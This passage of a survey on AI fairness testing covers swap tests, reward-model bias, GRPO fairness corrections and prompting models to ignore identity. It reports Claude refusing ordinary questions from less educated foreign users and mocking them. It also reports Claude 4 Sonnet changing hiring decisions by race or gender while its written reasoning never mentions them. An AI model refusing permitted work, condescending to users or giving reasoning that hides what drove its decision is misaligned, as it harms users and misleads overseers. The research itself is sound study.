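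Garg and colleagues' pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" is fairly easy to write because both religions have a place of worship. Much of religious life is harder to match. A Muslim user might ask whether she has to make up the Ramadan fasts she missed while ill. If only "Muslim" is changed to "Christian", a Christian is now asking about her Ramadan fasts. If "Ramadan" is also changed to "Lent", the question makes sense again, but it is a different question with different religious rules. If a model answers the Lent question better, it may know more about Christianity, or the Lent question may simply be easier.

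Testers tend to leave such texts out, as Young and Matthews did when a gender swap would have given men ovarian complaints. Leaving them out hardly matters in an emergency department, but a gynaecology clinic that followed the same rule would have to exclude most of its patients from the test.

### Passing every swap and failing a group

A swap test keeps the question the same, so it doesn't show how well the model answers the questions each group actually asks. This is why Garg and colleagues' case of two identity terms with no shared contexts is important.

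In this invented example, a chatbot gives the same answer to a question whether the user says "I'm a Christian" or "I'm a Muslim". A hundred users of each religion ask it one question each.

| Topic | Correct answers, whichever religion the user states | Questions from Christians | Questions from Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, cooking and other shared topics | 90% | 60 | 60 |
| Lent | 90% | 40 | 0 |
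| Ramadan | 50% | 0 | 40 |

The swap gap is zero in every row, but the Christians get 90 correct answers in total (54 on shared topics and 36 on Lent), while the Muslims get 74 (54 and 20).

To see where the difference comes from, write $w_g(t)$ for the share of group $g$'s questions that concern topic $t$, and $a_g(t)$ for the chatbot's accuracy on that topic when the user claims to belong to group $g$. The difference in accuracy between Christians ($C$) and Muslims ($M$) is

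$$\sum_t w_C(t)\,[a_C(t) - a_M(t)] \;+\; \sum_t [w_C(t) - w_M(t)]\,a_M(t).$$

A swap test can measure the first sum, which is the effect of changing the stated religion while the questions stay the same. The second sum comes from the difference between the groups' questions. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16.

Something similar happened with real comments. In one experiment, Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term on their training list with a single neutral marker before the classifier read the comment. Swapping one of those terms for another could no longer affect the score, so the swap gap fell to exactly zero. But the classifier still caught different shares of toxic comments for different identity terms, and the average difference between two terms rose from 8.2 to 11.4 percentage points. For harmless comments, the average difference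 in the share that passed fell from 8.4 to 3.9 points. Differences probably remained because people write about different groups in different words, and the marker hides only the group's name.

A difference in accuracy isn't automatically unfair. If chess players ask a chatbot harder questions than gardeners do, it can fairly answer a smaller share of them correctly. The developer might likewise argue that questions about Ramadan are harder than questions about Lent. One way to check is to give both sets of questions to people who know the subjects. If imams answer 95 per cent of the Ramadan questions correctly and priests do the same for Lent, the questions are probably about equally hard, and the problem lies with the chatbot. The developer could reply that the training text contained much more about Lent. That would explain the gap, but a developer who sold the chatbot to Muslims as a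 guide to religious practice would still be responsible for it.

### Moderation and reclaimed words

Comment filters on websites can cause the same problem by removing harmless posts about a subject that mostly one group discusses. Proebsting and colleagues, cited in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), call this "identity-related speech suppression". A tester can look for it without swaps by counting how many harmless posts about each group the filter removes.

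Reclaimed words are an especially hard case. Some gay people proudly call themselves "queer", a word that others long used as an insult. English has no insult for straight people with a similar history, so a tester can't write a matching post. According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, automated moderation doesn't capture communities' varied attitudes towards reclaimed language. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate reclaimed slurs.

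Those varied attitudes also make errors harder to count. If some gay readers find a post funny and others want it removed, the tester has no agreed list of harmless posts to check the filter against. Asking only gay readers would be better than asking a general panel, but it wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

### Framing

Even when a text has a good swapped copy, a tester can miss a difference in *framing* (how an answer presents people and facts). Suppose a user gives a chatbot notes on a fight in which Peter and Ahmed both threw punches, and asks for a one-line summary. The chatbot writes, "Ahmed attacked Peter." The tester then swaps the two names throughout the notes. A chatbot that treated the names alike would write, "Peter attacked Ahmed," but this one writes, "Peter and Ahmed got into a fight."

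The swap has worked, and anyone who reads the answers can see the difference. But a tester who had asked the chatbot a yes-or-no question, such as whether the men fought, would have got the same answer twice. Demir and colleagues make this criticism of forced-choice tests in general. They also criticise an earlier method that compared free text by its sentiment and shared words, because it couldn't distinguish a harmless rewording from a real change in the advice.

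They define invariance for open-ended answers in terms of what an answer conveys. Let $Y$ be the model's answer, and let $H(Y)$ stand for its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. For a pair of prompts $x$ and $x'$ that should get the same treatment, they require

$$p(H(Y) = h \mid x) \approx p(H(Y) = h \mid x')$$

for every possible $h$. In other words, the model should be about as likely to give a certain kind of answer to one prompt as to the other. As they admit, nobody has a general formula for $H$. A tester has to decide what to extract for each task: who hit whom in a news summary, for example, or which warnings appear in medical advice.

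### Do short tests predict what a model writes?

Short tests would still be useful if models that did well on them also wrote less biased text. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Bias in Language Models* by comparing a standard test of gender and occupation with three writing tasks.

The standard test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measures how likely the next word is to be male ("he", "his", "boy") or female. Lum and colleagues used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers. For the writing tasks, they had models write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have one of these jobs, a profile of an imaginary customer with that job, and a paragraph for English learners about someone with that job. They generated at least 30 texts per job and task, and used the pronouns to classify each text as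 about a man or a woman.

They scored both kinds of test in three ways. For occupation $o$, let $m_o$ and $f_o$ be the male and female shares, and let $s_o$ and $a_o$ be the shares that follow and contradict the stereotype. Over $O$ occupations,

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |m_o - f_o|, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (m_o - f_o), \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (s_o - a_o).$$

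A model that makes 90 per cent of its nurses women and 90 per cent of its builders men scores 0.8 on neutrality (lower is better), 0.8 on stereotype and zero on skew. A model that makes 90 per cent of both groups men also scores 0.8 on neutrality, but it scores zero on stereotype and 0.8 on skew. Someone choosing between these models has to know which fault matters more. A parent might want bedtime stories with as many women builders as men, while a company designing tools for builders might want customer profiles that match the workforce.

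Lum and colleagues ranked seven models on the standard test and on each writing task, then calculated the correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

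The nine correlations average 0.12. Results on the writing tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18 across nine models. Two of the nine, GPT-4 and Mixtral, were left out of the standard test because their providers didn't reveal next-word probabilities. A model's good performance on customer profiles therefore gave little reason to expect that it would do well on bedtime stories.

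These correlations are very uncertain. With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relation. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there is not yet evidence that standard tests are reliable guides to bias in real use. They also ran ten wordings of the standard test and ten of each writing prompt on the Llama-2 models, and the agreement remained low.

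Their prompts name a job and leave the gender to the model, so this isn't direct evidence about swap tests. But it gives testers no reason to assume that a model that passes a name swap in yes-or-no hiring decisions will also write fair references or stories. Others have also moved to longer texts. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the multiple-choice test BBQ by having ten models continue stories in English and Korean. Jeung, Jeon and colleagues also object that existing fairness tests focus on simple tasks, in *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2025).

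### Swapping the user's name

ChatGPT can remember a user's name from one chat to the next, which makes a more realistic swap possible. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real chats and had OpenAI's models answer them as if the user had a different first name. First-person fairness is fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards someone the chatbot is judging, such as a job applicant. Their 1.1 million requests covered 66 tasks, from debugging code to writing poems.

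There were too many answers for people to read, so GPT-4o rated them. Eloundou and colleagues gave it a request and two answers, and it rated whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. They didn't include which answer had gone to which name. When they had included that information, GPT-4o called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the labels.

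The rating also has to allow for chance. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a chatbot picks between these at random, whatever the user's name, then a quarter of the time it will give a woman the education projects and a man the engineering projects. That looks like a stereotype, but another quarter of the time it will do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

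$$h(x) = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype}).$$

For the chatbot that picks at random, $h(x)$ is 0.25 − 0.25, or zero.

Across randomly chosen requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent of pairs. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2 per cent when asked to write a story, while the other five models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of answers, such as their accuracy or clarity.

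The rate also depended on how the chatbot learned the name. For GPT-4o mini, it was roughly twice as high when the name came from the chatbot's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. A tester who only typed "My name is Ashley" into a profile would have underestimated the rate for users whose names were in memory.

These numbers depend on the rater's accuracy. For gender, its ratings correlated strongly with the average ratings of human volunteers (0.86). The correlation was lower for comparisons between Asian and White names (0.75) and Black and White names (0.67), and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The low rates it found for racial stereotypes are therefore less reassuring than the low rates for gender.

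Eloundou and colleagues also had the rater look for any consistent difference between the answers, harmful or not. This was the closest they came to measuring framing. For each pair, the rater chose the answer that better fitted a description, so choosing each name's answers 50 per cent of the time would mean no difference between the names.

| Description | Requests | Share of pairs in which the woman's answer fitted better |
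|---|---|---|
| Uses simpler language | All | 52.1% |
| Includes more specific examples | All | 48.7% |
| Uses female pronouns for the main character | Stories | 52.7% |
| Shows more of the characters' emotions | Stories | 52.1% |
| Has a slightly darker tone | Stories | 48.2% |

No single user would notice differences this small, and people might not see them at all. The rater's judgements of simple language correlated only 0.48 with human judgements. In one case, it rated one of two grammar corrections as simpler with full confidence, while 55 per cent of people preferred the other. Eloundou and colleagues call this part of the work a proof of concept.

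The evidence on framing is thus much weaker than the evidence on dialect, where Törnberg found large gaps in recent models. Eloundou and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and didn't measure whether the stories cast one group as attackers or victims more often than another. That kind of framing may have the most serious consequences in news or police reports.

### One question for every task

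Demir and colleagues object that Eloundou and colleagues asked the same question about harmful stereotypes for every task, without saying which tasks justified a difference. Racial stereotypes were relatively common when users asked for restaurant recommendations, because a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Many people would call that presumptuous and some would find it mildly helpful, but hardly anyone would defend a model that gave investment advice on the same basis.

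The question can also miss differences that don't fit a stereotype. Suppose Mary and John both ask about recurring headaches, and the model suggests an eye test only to John. No common stereotype links men with eye tests, so the rater could reasonably see no harm, even though Mary missed useful advice. Eloundou and colleagues rated quality separately, which might catch this if it happened often enough to lower women's average score. But if the model also gave women other advice that it left out for men, the averages could be equal even though both groups missed something.

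A better method would use a different question for each task. For headaches, a doctor could list what every answer should mention, and the tester could check both answers against the list. For bedtime stories, the tester might ask whether girls do things or mostly watch. This takes far more work than asking one question a million times. Someone also has to decide which differences each task allows, as Demir and colleagues did when they labelled their pairs.

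### What a model presumes about the user

Framing includes what an answer assumes about a person's ability, and there is clearer evidence for this. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in education, fluency in English and country of origin. The questions included 1,000 from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

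In one experiment, the researchers tried to isolate education by writing pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies but different schooling. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
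| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude did almost as well for the highly educated Iranian user as for a user with no biography, but it lost about 25 points when the same biography described little schooling. GPT-4 was hardly affected.

Llama's scores show why a tester needs more than one comparison. Every biography in this set lowered Llama's accuracy, and Llama was less accurate for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so the low scores for less educated users are not clear evidence of bias against them. In another experiment, with biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, Llama got about 89 per cent right for an educated American man, so a biography's wording can matter more than the education it describes. A paraphrased biography, like the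 paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used for gender swaps, would help to show how much the wording matters.

Claude also refused to answer 10.9 per cent of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent of questions without a biography. Some refusals concerned subjects that Claude would discuss with other users, including nuclear power, women's health and Judaism. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1 per cent for highly educated users. In one refusal, quoted in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper, Claude told the user that a term seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

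A model might reasonably explain a chemical reaction in simpler words to someone who left school early, but not choose a different answer to the exam question. The norm comes from the answer key, and the swap only shows which users get worse results. A model that answered 69 per cent of questions correctly for everyone would have passed the swap and still been worse for most users than Claude was.

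The effect may not be as large in real chats. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies, some of them from a prompt about someone "very uneducated", and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they imitate. Few users introduce themselves this way, although a chatbot with a memory might gradually collect the same facts. All three models are also from 2024. But exaggerated descriptions of education can't explain why Claude was significantly less accurate for women when pairs of biographies differed only in a man's or woman's name.

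### When to change the swap and when to count errors

Some of these failures call for a better swap or a better way to compare the answers, and others call for a measure that doesn't use swaps.

| Failure | Could a swap expose it? | What the tester needs to judge the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A summary blames Ahmed more than Peter | Yes, if the names change places everywhere | A record of who did what |
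| A user with little schooling gets wrong answers | Yes, with closely matched biographies | An answer key |
| A chatbot knows Lent better than Ramadan | Only roughly | Experts in both religions |
| Advice on recovery after childbirth is poor | No | Error rates on questions from women who have given birth |
| A filter removes reclaimed words | No | Labels from people in that community |

Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message of each conversation, because a different answer might have led the user to write a different second message. A tester could have another language model play the user. But if it writes differently as "Lakisha" than as "Emily", the test will mix that model's stereotypes with the chatbot's. Using the same messages for both names would avoid this but would leave out any difference in how real users respond to a discouraging answer.

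Eloundou and colleagues accept that swapping names can't detect bias connected with the topics people raise or the way they write. To measure it, a tester would collect real questions from members of each group, have people who know the subject mark the answers, and compare the error rates. This is slow, and small samples give imprecise results. With 100 questions from each religion, the 16-point gap between Christians and Muslims in the invented example would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 26 points. That would show that a gap exists but not whether it is minor or severe.

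The tester would also have to decide whether to count questions by topic or by user. A Christian student writing an essay on Ramadan gets the same poor answers as a Muslim who is fasting. Counting by topic would include both, while counting by user would show who is most affected. A hospital that wants to know whether its chatbot serves women well should probably count by user, because women also ask about broken wrists and asthma. It should count by topic if it wants to know what to fix.

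Even equal error rates wouldn't guarantee good service. As Eloundou and colleagues point out, "the chatbot which never responds has zero name bias". Similarly, a developer could close the gap between Christians and Muslims by making the chatbot worse at answering questions about Lent. This wouldn't help the Muslim user who missed part of Ramadan and needs a correct answer about those days. The developer therefore also has to set a minimum standard for questions like hers.

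## Train a model to treat the pairs alike

A developer who can measure how differently a model treats the two texts in a pair can also train it to treat them alike. The model then learns from the pairs, including any mistakes in how they were chosen.

### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues tried three training methods on their toxicity classifier in 2018. They used 35 of their identity terms in training and held out the rest to test whether the effect would extend to terms not used in training.

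*Blindness* uses the neutral marker described earlier to hide every training term from the classifier. *Augmentation* adds swapped copies to the training data and gives each copy the label of its original. If raters called a comment about gay people harmless, the classifier also trains on a copy about straight people, labelled harmless.

*Logit pairing* adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

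$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)}\, |g(x) - g(x')|$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss $J$, which is large when the score $f(x)$ is far from the raters' label $y$. The second sum compares each comment's logit $g(x)$, which is the score converted to log-odds, with the logit of a randomly chosen swapped copy $x'$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the difference counts. The original classifier scores "Some people are gay" at 0.98, a logit of 3.89, and the straight version at 0.02, a logit of −3.89, so this pair would add 7.78$\lambda$ to the loss.

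The gaps below are for harmless comments, and the last three columns show the scores for "Some people are …". "Christian" was one of the terms kept out of training.

| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | gay | straight | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
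| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness has the best possible gap on the training terms, but a website that removed every comment scoring above 0.5 would remove both the gay and the straight sentence, because the classifier had learned to treat the marker itself as a sign of toxicity. Logit pairing also made the two scores equal, but at a level where both sentences would stay up. The gap is almost the same for both classifiers, so it doesn't show this difference.

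Augmentation did much less. On sentences from templates, it even raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

None of the methods noticeably changed how well the classifier ranked comments by toxicity overall, but drawbacks appeared in comments that mention identity groups. With strong pairing, the average gap between two identity terms in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112, although the gap in the share of harmless comments classified correctly fell from 0.084 to 0.041. Garg and colleagues looked at 83 toxic comments that the original classifier caught and the paired one missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these comments belonged to asymmetric pairs, where the comment was toxic because of the group it named. None of the 20 toxic comments that only the paired classifier caught was asymmetric.

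A much weaker penalty, with $\lambda = 0.05$, halved the gap to 0.071 and slightly reduced both differences between groups. A developer might well prefer that classifier, even though it does worse on the swap test.

Garg and colleagues also tried, without success, to protect asymmetric pairs by applying the penalty only to comments labelled harmless. With $\lambda = 1$, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, and pairing had made the lists for different identity terms nearly the same, so it couldn't easily distinguish "gay" from "straight" even in an insult.

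### How reward training widens the gap

Demir and colleagues wanted to know what training with a reward model does to a language model that starts out treating groups alike. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 conversations that didn't refer to any people. The resulting model was largely invariant but not very helpful.

They then trained it with a common method called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers and the reward model gives each a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts this to

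$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the 16 rewards, and makes answers with a positive $z_i$ more likely. Demir and colleagues used only their invariant pairs. The answers became more helpful by the reward model's measure, but the differences between groups grew.

To find out why, they took answers that contained no racial or gendered words and had the reward model score each one under both prompts of its pair. The same answer scored 0.243 points higher on average under a prompt that described the user as White rather than Black, and 0.236 higher under a male prompt than a female one. Answers scored higher under the White prompt in 69.0 per cent of comparisons, and under the male prompt in 73.8 per cent.

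That preference for White and male prompts didn't widen the gap. GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so adding 0.24 to all 16 rewards changes nothing. But scoring an answer under the White prompt instead of the Black one raised its reward by 0.331 if it was written for the White prompt, and by only 0.153 if it was written for the Black prompt. Half of the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus an answer gets for matching the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. GRPO responds to this bonus because some of the 16 answers are more tailored to the user's group than others, and those answers tend to get higher rewards.

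Reward models trained on other data have different preferences. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "I am a woman." at the start of an answer. A reward model trained on votes from a legal advice forum on Reddit preferred the answer with that sentence to the same answer without it 98.8 per cent of the time. When they added the sentence to the worse of two answers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, from 79 per cent.

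Reward models trained on Reddit votes generally favoured "woman" over "man" and "black" over "white", the opposite of what Demir and colleagues found in their reward models. Models trained on Anthropic's collection of machine-written answers mostly preferred answers without such an opening sentence. Kumar and colleagues attribute these differences to the preference data, because language models with different initial leanings had similar ones after training on the same votes. They acknowledge that real answers rarely begin this way. Even so, a reward model this easily swayed could pass its preferences on to a chatbot.

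Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested larger models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They had 29 models judge applicants for 177 occupations, and compared ten of the models with versions that had completed only the first stage of training, on ordinary text. The fully trained models chose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8 per cent more often than White ones, and disabled applicants 6 per cent less often than others. In the ten comparisons, the later training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large and the penalty for disability two and a half times as large.

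Those multiples are less alarming than they sound. The later training also increased the weight on qualifications by 235 to 352 per cent, because almost nothing in the application had affected the earlier versions' decisions. Much of the increase may therefore come from models starting to use the application at all. An employer would still have a model whose decisions depend on race, sex and disability.

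### Four ways to compare two answers

Demir and colleagues tried four changes to the training. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts in a pair, $y$ and $y'$ the model's answers to them, and $r(x, y)$ the reward for answer $y$ under prompt $x$.

**Response matching** adds a penalty to the GRPO loss for predicting different next words after the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \text{JSD}(q_t, q'_t)\right]$$

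$q_t$ and $q'_t$ are the model's next-token probabilities at position $t$ under $x$ and $x'$, given the same words so far. $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is close to logit pairing applied token by token. It also penalises harmless differences, such as writing "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

**Reward symmetrization** averages an answer's rewards under both prompts:

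$$r^{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\right]$$

The function $\tau$ rewrites the answer for the other group, changing "she" to "he" or "Black" to "White" by fixed rules that leave phrases like "Black Friday" alone. An answer that scores well only under its own prompt gets a lower average reward. But an unequal answer can still score higher than an equal one, since rewards of 10 and 2 average 6, while rewards of 5 and 5 average 5.

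**Reward expectation matching** compares the average reward for each prompt. If $\mu = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ and $\mu' = \mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]$, it tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2.$$

The gradient of this loss, which gives the direction in which training must move, has one term for each prompt:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = (\mu - \mu')\nabla\mu - (\mu - \mu')\nabla\mu'$$

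Reducing the loss therefore lowers the higher average and raises the lower one, and the push is stronger when the gap is larger. GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so Demir and colleagues turn the gradient into a correction:

$$r_i^{\text{exp}} = z_i - \alpha\,(\bar r_{-i} - \bar r')(r_i - \bar r_{-i})$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, $\bar r'$ is the average for the other prompt, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, which they set to 0.1. Because the first average leaves out answer $i$, that answer's reward doesn't affect the gap used to adjust it.

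Suppose the answers to a man average 8 and the answers to a woman average 5. An answer to the man that is 2 points better than his others loses 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, and an answer to the woman that is 2 points better than her others gains 0.6 from the matching correction. The correction therefore equalizes the answers partly by discouraging good answers to the man. If the spread of his rewards is 2, his better answer still keeps a positive reward of about 0.4, so training still improves his answers, but more slowly.

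**Transformed reward expectation matching** addresses a flaw in that comparison. A reward model learns from choices between answers to the same prompt, so a reward of 8 under one prompt need not mean the same as a reward of 8 under another. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to every answer under the man's prompt. The average rewards here are invented, and $\tau$ rewrites an answer whenever it is moved to the other person's prompt.

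| What the model does | Her answer, her prompt | His answer, her prompt | His answer, his prompt | Her answer, his prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both the same advice | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Gives her better advice | 8 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Plain expectation matching compares the score of her answer under her prompt with the score of his answer under his. In the first row the scores differ by 2 points, so training changes answers that already agree. In the second row both answers score 8, so training doesn't correct the difference in advice.

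The transformed version compares both answers under her prompt, and then both under his:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}^{\tau} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

In the first row both differences are zero, so the loss is zero. In the second, the differences are 2 and −2 and the loss is 4. The 2-point bonus cancels because it applies to both answers in each comparison.

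Even this version compares only average rewards. If one user always got answers worth 6 and the other got answers worth 2 or 10 with equal probability, both would average 6. Two answers with different advice could also earn the same reward. Because $\tau$ changes only listed words, it can't rewrite a name or an assumption about someone's life.

### What the training achieved

On the forced-choice tests, ordinary reward training produced the largest gap on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on difference-awareness questions where the groups should be treated the same. Response matching did well on these tests. But on BBQ, every trained model looked less biased than the starting model, including the one with no correction. A developer who used only BBQ would conclude that ordinary reward training had made the model fairer.

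For free text, Demir and colleagues had three language models score each answer on whether its advice, tone and assumptions about ability would be the same for the other group, and whether it added unrequested remarks about identity. Ordinary training scored lowest on all four criteria. Transformed expectation matching had the highest overall score, while response matching did much worse than expected from its forced-choice results.

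Their samples show how this happened. After response matching, the model told a White user who asked about saving that race had no bearing on the matter. It referred a Black user to Black-led banks and churches, added several paragraphs of encouragement, and said that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70 per cent faster than those who don't. Some users might want to hear about the banks, but few would want the statistic. The average divergence between next-token probabilities for this pair was only 0.005. In a 500-token answer, complete disagreement at two or three tokens would produce that average. Once one answer contains "As a Black person", everything after it can differ from the other answer, but the penalty barely changes because it always compares the two prompts after the *same* words.

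Reward symmetrization had a different problem. When asked to explain two kinds of mortgage, the model gave a man a plain comparison. It gave a woman the same comparison plus a section of "considerations for women", which recommended the safer mortgage on the grounds that women earn less and interrupt their careers. Demir and colleagues suspect that remarks like these score well under both prompts, so averaging the rewards doesn't discourage them.

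Transformed expectation matching did better when users asked for help choosing a Medicare plan for a "black grandma" or a "white grandma". The ordinary model said the black grandmother needed "culturally competent, patient-centered support". The corrected model gave both users much the same practical steps. On a 0 to 100 scale, the weaker of each model's two answers scored 46.88 for the ordinary model and 95.31 for the corrected one.

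These are selected examples, and the scores are limited because each judge saw only one of the two answers and had to imagine the other. The judges' agreement was also only modest after correcting for chance, though averaging over many answers reduces that noise.

None of the four methods restored the starting model's invariance. They slowed the growth of the differences but didn't stop it, and plain expectation matching still ended with a DiscrimEval gap far above the initial one. Even after transformed matching, the reward model scored answers written for a prompt's own group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher, whereas at the start there was almost no difference. Doubling $\alpha$ to 0.2 reduced the DiscrimEval gap further but also lowered the reward and the judges' scores, so the developer has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a smaller gap.

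Demir and colleagues then tested whether training for invariance makes a model ignore identity when it matters. They mixed in dependent pairs, whose answers ought to differ, and applied the corrections only to the invariant pairs. According to the judges, the corrected models still used race and gender when the request called for it. Their answers on dependent pairs stayed about as good as the starting model's, while the ordinary model's got worse.

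The forced-choice results were less encouraging. Transformed matching got fewer questions right than ordinary training when the groups really differed, and its DiscrimEval gap ended as large as ordinary training's. All these results come from one small model and one reward model, so the ranking of the methods might change with others.

### Telling a model to ignore identity

Asking the model not to discriminate would be much easier than training it. Tamkin and colleagues had some success with this in short decision questions, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that it stopped working when they made the task more like real hiring. They added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12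 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts kept the same instructions against bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model can work out what it would have decided without knowing someone's identity. They rewrote 65 of DiscrimEval's decisions for each combination of two genders and four races, giving 520 prompts, and added a version of each decision that omits race and gender and uses "they" as the pronoun. A model's answer to that version is its blind answer, which shows what it actually decides without knowing the person's race or gender. The table gives the average distance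 from the blind answer, in log-odds of "yes".

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown in the same chat | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 would raise the chance of "yes" from 50 to 79 per cent. Every instruction increased the distance, and asking the models to imagine not knowing increased it most. But some instructions reduced the average advantage of particular groups, so a tester who looked only at group averages would have missed how far individual decisions had moved.

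The instructions may be only part of the problem, since adding any sentence might change the answers. A suitable baseline would be a sentence of similar length that is unrelated to identity.

The successful method let a model consult a fresh copy of itself. A person can't forget an applicant's race, but a model can send a redacted question to a copy that never saw it. The models did this unreliably on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in 30 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 per cent, and they often left "he" or "she" in the question. When Christian and Mazor supplied a properly redacted question and the copy's answer, both models mostly followed that answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind answer than when they had no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

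The models could still overrule the copy. In a related experiment, they judged disputes between the user and someone else, and each consulted a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted 83 per cent of the copy's verdicts that favoured the user and 76 per cent of those that didn't. Consulting a copy at least leaves a record that a developer can inspect, which Claude's reasoning about the résumés did not.

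Consulting a blind copy helps only when the decision should ignore identity, as with the loan application but not the haemoglobin result. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires awareness of identity. Redaction can also miss clues to identity, such as a dialect or the name of a historically Black college.

### Has the model learned the norm or the list?

Unlike a model that learned only a list of interchangeable words, a model that learned the norm behind its training pairs would treat groups alike even if the pairs never mentioned them, and would still distinguish "black power" from "white power".

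Garg and colleagues' paired classifier looks like the second kind. It had learned to treat 35 words as much the same, which is roughly what the penalty trained it to do. Its gap fell by almost 99 per cent on the terms it had trained on but by only 16 per cent on the others. It also gave nearly equal scores to toxic comments and their swapped copies, even though many of the copies should have scored differently.

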